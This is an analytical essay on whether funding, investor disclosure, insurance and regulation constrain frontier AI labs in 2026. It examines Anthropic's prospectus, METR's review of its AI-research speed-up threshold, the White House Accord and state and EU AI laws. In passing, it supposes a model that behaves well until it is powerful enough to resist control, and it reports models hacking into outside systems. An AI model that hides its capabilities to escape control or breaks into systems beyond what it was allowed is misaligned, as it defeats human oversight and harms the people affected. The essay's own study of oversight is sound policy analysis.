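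Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any part that hinders it. He expects evaluators to be weak if they depend on a lab's permission. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic might soon apply for a job there, and would sit beside people who earn several times as much. If Anthropic's funders paid the evaluator a competitive salary, the evaluator would no longer be independent of them.

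A slowdown that protects Anthropic's lead could still reduce risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading developer takes more care when its lead is larger. Karpf's argument about the conflict of interest is a stronger reason to have someone other than Anthropic write and enforce the terms of a slowdown than to reject the proposal.

Anthropic partly agrees with that. One goal in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for AI safety to be "a universal practice backstopped by law," and Amodei's second essay proposed legislation. But a company that asks for regulation can still try to shape it in its own favor. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

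### Refusing the Pentagon

The best-known case of a lab refusing a powerful customer began in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (the Pentagon), directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

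On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision, but on September 25 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, whether the department or its contractors used it. The ruling left the exclusion in place. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company was weighing its options.

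The direct cost was probably small for a company of Anthropic's size. In July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, or about a day and a half of sales at its May 2026 revenue rate. The exclusion also affected contractors, and the label may have deterred other customers, so the full cost could be much larger.

Investors kept buying Anthropic's shares during the dispute. The company's valuation more than doubled between its February round, which closed two weeks before the refusal, and its May round, when the dispute was still unresolved. Axios suggested in June that some investors might discount the shares because of Anthropic's public benefit status, particularly if a dispute like this one drew attention to it. The November listing still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, two months after it lost in court. The price might have been higher without the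 dispute, but investors were clearly willing to buy without Anthropic giving in.

Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and earned most of its revenue from businesses, so it could afford to lose the Pentagon's contract. A lab that needed the contract to survive might have accepted the terms. But it is hard to say that the money made the refusal possible, because Anthropic's leaders may have been willing to refuse at almost any level of funding. Having many customers may also have protected the company more than having rich investors.

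The refusal also limited only how one customer could use Claude, whereas a safety framework can require a developer to slow its research or delay a release. If a rival accepts the terms Anthropic rejected, the military can still use AI for the same purposes. Anthropic lost some sales by refusing, but a pause could have made it lose ground to every rival. On February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published the policy that dropped its unilateral pause commitment.

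Anthropic's decision in November to delay training is closer to what a pause commitment would require. Twelve days after the company priced its shares, Amodei said it was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure the model met safety standards, according to PBS News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the delay cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for six weeks, the company would lose about $0.8 billion, or 0.3% of its reserve. The listing made that loss easy to afford, but it may not have been necessary for the delay, since OpenAI paused some of its training in August without a listing.

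### What customers and investors ask for

Business customers have good reason to want a reliable model, because they answer for its mistakes. A Fortune section headed "Safety leads to sales" connected Anthropic's research on alignment (getting models to follow human intentions) and interpretability with what businesses want from AI. Trout argues that competition already pushes labs to work on hallucinations (invented claims that a model presents as fact), because a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage.

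Tsoy found that customer demand may still leave the AI company investing too little in safety. In the same model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment by both the AI company and its customers. But a strict minimum lowers their profits, which could slow adoption or drive the AI company out of the market.

There is less evidence that investors reward safety. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the company loosened its safety framework in October 2024, and to 1.7 a year later. While those lower grades were public, Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The grades didn't deter investors, who may have cared about them but cared much more about revenue.

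The prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought investors wanted. Mowshowitz found that it downplayed both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect a reputation for making such sacrifices to raise the share price.

Large funds do have one reason to care more about safety than an ordinary shareholder would. Axios expects most institutional investors to buy shares across the whole AI sector. A fund with shares in several labs loses money if an accident at one damages the others, so it bears more of what Gan calls the hazard externality. It also gains little when one lab takes sales from another, so it has less interest in which lab wins what Gan calls the prize.

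But a fund that wants more caution can't force it by shareholder vote at most of these companies, because the founders can outvote everyone else. The vote totals can also understate a proposal's support among other shareholders. Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, so a safety proposal he opposed would get only about 20% even if half of the other votes favored it.

### What insurers could demand

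Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a direct reason to prevent them. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, refuse to cover it unless it follows certain practices, and pay for safety research. But insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else will pay for part of the damage, which economists call moral hazard. In a December 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurers would prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.

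He finds little need for insurers to police small, frequent accidents, since customers already punish labs for them. Insurers could do more about rare catastrophes that mainly hurt people who never bought the product. A lab that prevents such a disaster has to pay for the precautions now and gains no obvious advantage over its rivals.

Ordinary policies give insurers little financial reason to check whether a lab is preventing a catastrophe, because the policies limit what an insurer would have to pay for one. They almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim.

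Limited liability could also make labs careless if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, which economists call being "judgment-proof." Trout considered whether labs could pay a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Google and Meta could easily pay it. He thought it might bankrupt Anthropic, which he then valued at about $60 billion, though investors might have rescued it. It was also uncertain whether OpenAI could pay.

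Anthropic's reserve of roughly $250 billion could now cover that liability about twelve times over. This supports the argument that funding makes a lab more responsible, at least for accidents of that size. But Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that a lack of assets wasn't the main problem. He doubted that Altman or Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

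Trout puts more weight on the race for market share. Investors were paying about 30 times annual revenue for Anthropic and 75 times for OpenAI, prices that made sense only if both companies grew very fast. He argues that this pressure leads young companies to favor research that raises revenue soon over research on rare disasters. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

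The leading labs are no longer short of cash, but they are still under pressure to grow. Anthropic's listing valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI's autumn round valued it at about 31 times its annualized revenue. Both multiples are lower than before, but investors are still paying mostly for future growth. A lab can therefore have enough money to cover the costs of an accident while its investors still expect it to move quickly.

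Trout doesn't expect the market to produce the kind of insurance that would help. He proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a "pure captive," an insurer owned by the company it covers. A joint insurer would have a reason to inspect every developer, because they would all share the losses from an accident at any one of them.

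No insurer could cover the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, and even a very large policy would pay out at most about $20 billion. Trout responds that smaller catastrophes may have some of the same causes, so an insurer that prevents a $20 billion accident may also make a much worse one less likely. That depends on how similar the causes are. Better security against theft could prevent both kinds of disaster, but a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control might never cause the smaller accident that would alert an insurer.

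## Whether risk disclosures to investors change anything

The compulsory insurance that Trout proposes doesn't exist yet, so no insurer inspects the labs for signs of a coming catastrophe. Investors do receive disclosures about the danger, but the lab writes them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #86* that Anthropic was the first company focused solely on AI to sell shares to the public. This makes its prospectus the best test so far of whether such disclosures affect what a lab does.

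### Why companies warn their own investors

US rules require a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material factors that make the shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the company's filing misstated a material fact or misled them by leaving one out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks running the sale are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

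Disclosing a risk protects the company legally. If the share price falls after an event that the prospectus clearly described, buyers will struggle to argue that the company misled them. Specific warnings can also protect the company when an optimistic forecast turns out wrong. Congress gave companies broader protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so a company listing for the first time has even more reason to spell out what could go wrong.

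Leaving out a risk can cost a company far more than including a paragraph of warning. Anthropic sold about 1.13 billion shares at $83, including the extra shares that the banks bought. If it had hidden a serious risk and the price fell to $60 when the risk came out, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion in total. The company could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes.

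The website The State of AI argued that existential risk used to be "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, because naming the danger set its brand apart, but that a prospectus is different because it carries legal liability. Liability does discourage a company from playing a risk down, but the law mostly punishes warning too little, so an alarming sentence carries little legal risk. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely fear a catastrophe, but their lawyers would have wanted the warning either way, so a reader can't tell from the warning alone how worried management is.

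### What Anthropic told investors

In its SEC filing, Anthropic spends about 90 pages on risk and says its products could pose "existential risk to humanity," according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). NPR reported that the company also told investors there was "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. According to Sharma, the filing says these assessments may lead Anthropic to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use.

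The warning about delays could strengthen safety a little by making a delay easier to defend. If Anthropic holds a model back and the share price drops, shareholders can't easily complain that they weren't warned. But the warning doesn't oblige the company to delay anything.

Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and in the passive voice. It treats most cases where models don't do what people intend as ordinary engineering problems. It also says, on his reading, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. The filing therefore lists both AI's dangers and falling behind in AI as risks to investors. Both risks are real, but listing them doesn't show which one management would accept to avoid the other.

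Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus for those risks. The gap exists because disclosure law is meant to protect people who buy shares. Harm to other people belongs in the filing only if it could also hurt the company, for example through lawsuits or new regulation. Alphabet's and Meta's annual reports likewise treat AI mainly as a source of legal costs and damage to the companies' reputations. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't compare its warnings with Anthropic's.

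### A threshold that moved from "not yet" to "met"

One of Anthropic's disclosures was specific enough for outsiders to check. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI assistance doubles the pace of AI progress. In 2026, Anthropic denied that it had reached this threshold, then declared within three months that it had.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-August | Anthropic's risk report puts the speed-up below the threshold |
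| By November 3 | The amended prospectus says Anthropic may soon meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR says the July models had plausibly crossed it |
| November 10 | A second amendment says Anthropic has met it, based on expected progress |
| November 18 | Critics publish their statement, and Anthropic prices its shares |
| November 19 | The shares begin trading |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a training delay |

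In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It acknowledged being less confident about this than before, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. METR also read a less definite private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in that version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

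Anthropic's public statement was literally correct, since 1.97 is less than two, but the measurement was far too uncertain to distinguish between those figures. If the true figure was equally likely to be above or below 1.97, the chance that Anthropic had already passed two was close to half. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not enough to justify a plain "not yet."

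In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It disagreed only about whether the models had crossed an early warning line, which is meant to be reached before the danger arises.

METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had given it access. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although labs give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic could redact the review, but METR was free to disclose any redactions and say whether they mattered. For an earlier review of another part of the same report, Anthropic had the right to block publication. Anthropic made no cuts to that earlier review, according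 to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also acknowledged that redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

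The wording of the prospectus changed over the same days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the first amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the second that it had determined that it met it. The determination was based on "what we expect from future models," not on current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the amendment is about where the research is heading.

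Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to update the wording. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for saying that users' data could be misused when it already had been. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it without deciding the question. Once Anthropic had concluded that it met the threshold, continuing to tell investors that it might meet it would have been risky.

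METR's review, published five days earlier, may have contributed to that conclusion. But the first amendment was already public by then, and Anthropic had seen METR's work in advance to redact it. The company may also have reached the same view from the same data. Either way, the declaration is good evidence that outside review and disclosure rules can together make a company's public statements more accurate.

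### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold didn't automatically require Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic presents the policy's table of safeguards for each capability level as a recommendation for the whole industry, because the total risk depends on what several developers do. Anthropic's own remaining duties to delay apply when it has a highly capable model and either has a clear lead or can show that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk.

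Under that wording, neither duty clearly applied in November. Anthropic said its current models hadn't met the threshold, and it would have struggled to show a clear lead because OpenAI was close behind. The policy's rule on outside reviews of risk reports might give outsiders more to read, but it doesn't limit training.

Anthropic did not rewrite the policy in response. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed the July version as current and called it a "voluntary framework." Anthropic also announced no change to its training or release plans in the twenty days after the declaration. Its response was similar in August, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." The company said then that it did not plan to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos, but that it was not slowing development broadly, according to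 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

On November 30, however, Anthropic did change its plans. It announced a training delay of at least six weeks, which moved the main run for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

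The training delay nearly meets the test for a real constraint, because the old date, the new date and a safety reason are all public. It is much harder to show that the prospectus caused the delay. Amodei presented the measures as voluntary steps toward the legislation he proposes. Anthropic might have found it awkward to do nothing just after telling investors that AI would soon double the pace of its research. But embedded evaluators, public criticism and its leaders' own worries could each have led to the same decision. Disclosure changed Anthropic's statements about the threshold, but it has not been shown to have changed the company's actions.

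### The critics' statement

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first," and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." The signers included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, including both people who want AI development to stop and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go as fast as possible.

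The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) alongside the statement. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), CAIS accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The first charge fits Mowshowitz's independent reading of the prospectus, and the second is documented. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" goes too far, since the company published the new policy with its reasons and a list of the changes. The lobbying charge is harder to judge, partly because Anthropic has also asked for stricter rules.

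Some signers have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement, although it singles out the lab with the best grade on the institute's index. This doesn't necessarily mean he is contradicting himself, because the best grade was only a C+ and the statement criticizes a company that advertises itself as safe.

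The share sale went ahead at a record size, but it was a poor test of the statement's influence. Anthropic priced its shares on the day the statement appeared, and large investors had been studying the company for weeks. The statement also contained no specific request to investors, such as to refuse to buy shares until Anthropic restored its pause commitment.

### The argument that companies absorb disclosure

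Sociologists have long studied organizations that comply with a demand without changing how they work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt offices, plans and procedures partly because outsiders regard them as proper. This brings legitimacy, which in turn brings money and support. When the procedures would interfere with the work, organizations keep the procedures but loosen their connection to the work, which sociologists call decoupling. They also avoid close inspection, because an inspector might notice that the work doesn't follow the procedures.

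*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) applied a similar idea to American civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about how employers should show that they complied, so they created equal-opportunity offices and written rules. These were visible signs of effort whether or not they changed who got hired. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) later found that federal judges had increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, which meant that companies had helped to define what the law required of them.

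A critic could describe Anthropic in the same terms. The company wrote the threshold, measured its own progress toward it and announced when it had reached it. The policy then required mostly more documents. Investors got a thorough account of the danger, the company got legal protection and a record amount of money, and the research continued. If something later goes wrong, Anthropic can cite its reports as evidence that it took care.

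But the theory doesn't explain everything that happened. Meyer and Rowan would expect a company with a purely ceremonial policy to keep inspectors out, but Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR relied on records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Still, a company that only wanted to look careful could have offered much less access.

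Anthropic's risk reports are also more than an empty ritual, because outsiders learn from them. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be skeptical of them, because the August report revealed new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. Edelman didn't claim that symbolic structures never matter, either. The people a company hires to run them may take the job seriously and push for real changes. A team that has to defend a number to METR every few months has some influence over how the company measures its progress, and perhaps eventually over how it responds to the results.

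### How disclosure could still bite

A warning that helps protect Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits can also help other plaintiffs sue it. If one of its models broke into a hospital's computers and patients came to harm, shareholders who lost money would find it hard to sue because the prospectus disclosed that the safeguards might fail. The warning wouldn't bind the patients, who never bought shares, and their lawyers could quote it to show that the company foresaw this kind of harm. A general warning wouldn't prove negligence, but a record showing that Anthropic knew of a specific flaw and released the model anyway would be much stronger evidence. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control, so this kind of evidence may soon matter.

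Lying to investors is also riskier for a company than breaking a safety promise. If Anthropic deliberately put a false statement in its filing, the people responsible could go to prison for up to five years, and buyers could sue for the money they lost. Someone who relied on an abandoned pause commitment usually has no financial loss to claim. Repeating a safety promise in a prospectus therefore makes it riskier to fake. But companies know this, and a careful lawyer would replace "we will pause" with "we may pause," which stays true whatever the company later decides.

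The liability also has gaps. Buyers must sue over a prospectus within three years of the offering, so they could not use this law if a danger that Anthropic should have disclosed in 2026 was discovered only in 2030. Anthropic can be liable for false statements in its later reports to shareholders, but plaintiffs have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. And securities law doesn't stop a company from carrying out a dangerous plan that it has disclosed truthfully.

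### What a successful share sale can show

Investors paid $83 a share after receiving 90 pages of risk disclosures, but they may have taken the warnings into account. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) found that American companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that share prices reflected the information. Those were mostly ordinary business risks, but the finding suggests that some investors do read this part of a filing.

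The share price may already have included a discount for the risk of an accident. If investors thought there was a 5% chance that an accident would wipe out the company, a share otherwise worth $87.37 would sell for $83. The discount would total about $79 billion across the company. Nobody would see it, because there is no identical company without the risk whose price could be compared with Anthropic's.

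Other buyers, who had heard blunter warnings, may have read these and not believed them. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September had said the labs were "gambling with our lives," and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

Even an investor who accepted those odds might have bought shares, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and bankrupted Anthropic, they would lose at most the $1.5 trillion the company was worth, and at least 85% of the cost would fall on other people.

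The risk of extinction should affect the share price even less. Investors normally pay less for a share that might become worthless while other assets keep their value, but extinction would make all assets worthless. The risk might be a reason to save less, but it isn't a reason to prefer government bonds to Anthropic's shares. Investors could therefore believe the warning and still pay a high price, so a high price isn't evidence that the danger is small.

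Share prices could be more informative about how investors respond to safety news, but there doesn't yet seem to be a study of how AI safety incidents affect the shares of listed labs. In one case, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement of the training delay. Parekh, citing Reuters, linked the rise to the news. Tallarita expected a safety decision that hurts profits to have the opposite effect. However, the shares had dipped below $83 the week before and recovered by at least 10% before the announcement, so an 8% move wasn't unusual.

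A proper study would compare the change in share price after each incident with the change expected from the wider market's movement, then average the differences. It would need many incidents. If a lab's shares typically moved 5% a day for unrelated reasons, a single incident would have to move them by about 10% to stand out, whereas an average over 25 incidents could reveal an effect of 2%. The best-known incident so far, the Hugging Face attack, involved OpenAI, which has no public share price. Google and Meta do have one, but the effect of an AI incident is hard to separate from the many other things that move the shares of companies that size.

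## Whether government scrutiny changes what companies do

Governments have powers over a lab that its shareholders lack, and in some places they can take a product off the market. But when several labs' models hacked into outside systems in 2026, the main US federal response was an agreement that relies on the companies to check themselves.

### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump wants federal agencies to use for AI.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the Accord recommends:

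- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The Accord imposes no penalties or new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. It also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so the race in Gan's model stays as fast as before.

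That omission matters if racing is itself a major danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics, in which a race leads developers to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest expected severity. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. Their average estimate fell to 10% or less when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical steps to reduce the risks. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest that many experts think policy can reduce the danger from racing.

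Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Earlier that day, he had vowed not to "stifle" AI. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial argument that safety is how a company earns trust. The Accord also has the advantage of speed, since six companies could sign it in an afternoon, while Congress might take years to pass a law.

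Amodei signed too, but told reporters the Accord was only "a start," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In Basu's reading, it "formalizes industry self-regulation." Twelve days earlier, Karpf had made a related objection to Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, comparing outside monitoring without government enforcement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

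The comparison fits the Accord well because the Accord's four layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts. But after Enron, Congress created a regulator for accounting firms and barred the firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. No such regulator oversees an AI auditor hired under the Accord.

### What the signatories have done since

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for the board committees is softer, as the companies only "will aim to" have them meet by that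 date, in White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

In the first ten weeks, the Accord's main public result was a list of dates. Whether the companies will do anything new to meet them depends on what they were already doing. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that the signatories had already adopted several of the recommended practices. Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Foundation had a safety committee that could halt a release. Those two companies could probably comply with most of the Accord without changing much.

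Meta and SpaceX may have to change more, because neither has a comparable body. A committee of independent directors could at least hear about problems that managers would prefer to keep to themselves. The committee would still depend on Zuckerberg or Musk, who could replace its members.

Federal officials can also apply pressure informally. In June, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer, a more specific request than anything in the Accord.

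### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train very large models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model's risks by the day they release it, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. The fine for breaking the law or their own framework is at most $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

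SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a release. No official has to approve the model or the report, and a company can publish both on the same day. The requirement that a company follow its own framework comes closest to preventing a release, but the company can rewrite the framework and has 30 days to publish the change with a justification. As the law is worded, a company whose framework forbade a release could amend it, release the model the next day, and publish the change and justification weeks later. The law also bans materially false statements about compliance, so the company couldn't legally lie about having done this.

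New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. It gives a new state office the power to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That power may matter more than the current text, because the office can respond to evasion without waiting for a new law.

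Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit by an independent outsider, which neither of the other states does, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Large developers don't have to comply with the audit and framework requirements until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together set a de facto national standard, since a frontier developer will operate in all of them.

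The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document its models and summarize their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. It can also restrict a model's availability or order the company to withdraw it, but companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

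| Measure | Main duties for large developers | Can officials take a model off the market? | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in revenue at $47bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | No | None | – |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report risks and incidents | No | $1m per violation | 11 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | No | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 11 minutes, then 34 |
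| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus outside audits from 2028 | No | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 11 minutes, then 34 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents | Yes | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 11 days |

### Eleven minutes or eleven days

The last column uses the annual revenue rate that Anthropic announced in May 2026, $47 billion. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. By the third quarter, Anthropic was taking in that much in less than eight minutes. A fine weakens as a company grows unless it is set as a share of revenue.

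Suppose a company at that revenue rate could gain a tenth of a week's sales, or $90 million, by skipping a required step and releasing a model a week early. A state fine of $1 million, even if it were certain, would take away only about 1% of the gain, so the state fines alone would hardly affect the decision. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.41 billion, so the company would expect to lose money by skipping the step if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was more than about 6%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a company that broke the law would also have to worry about lawsuits and its reputation.

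A fine based on a share of turnover can be small for a fast-growing company, because the EU uses the previous year's figure. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $390 million, or less than four days of sales at the $40 billion annual rate it had reached by the autumn of 2026.

A power to block a release avoids these problems. The cost to the company rises automatically with the value of the model, and the company can't decide to pay and carry on. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI two months before the order, but the money didn't protect OpenAI from it. That case involved privacy rules and one national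 market. An American official who blocked a model nationwide would face far more pressure to back down.

A judge can also require specific changes in how a company works, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court. However, courts usually act after something has gone wrong, and a case can take years.

### How money influences the rules

Companies can also lobby to change the rules, which costs them little. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. At its May 2026 rate, Anthropic brings in that much revenue in roughly half an hour.

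Election spending is much larger, and AI money has gone to both sides. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light national rules instead of separate state laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta reportedly put $65 million into its own committees for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. In these early figures, the money for lighter regulation totals $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift, but this leaves out Public First Action's other donors and most of the 2026 campaign.

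Both of the earlier state laws had their fines cut by 90% before they were final. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York then cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Industry pressure is a plausible cause, but New York was also matching California's law. Even the original $30 million fine was less than six hours of revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion.

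Governments also have reasons to go easy on the labs without any lobbying, since slowing the labs might slow the economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Much of that equipment was imported, so the true contribution was smaller.

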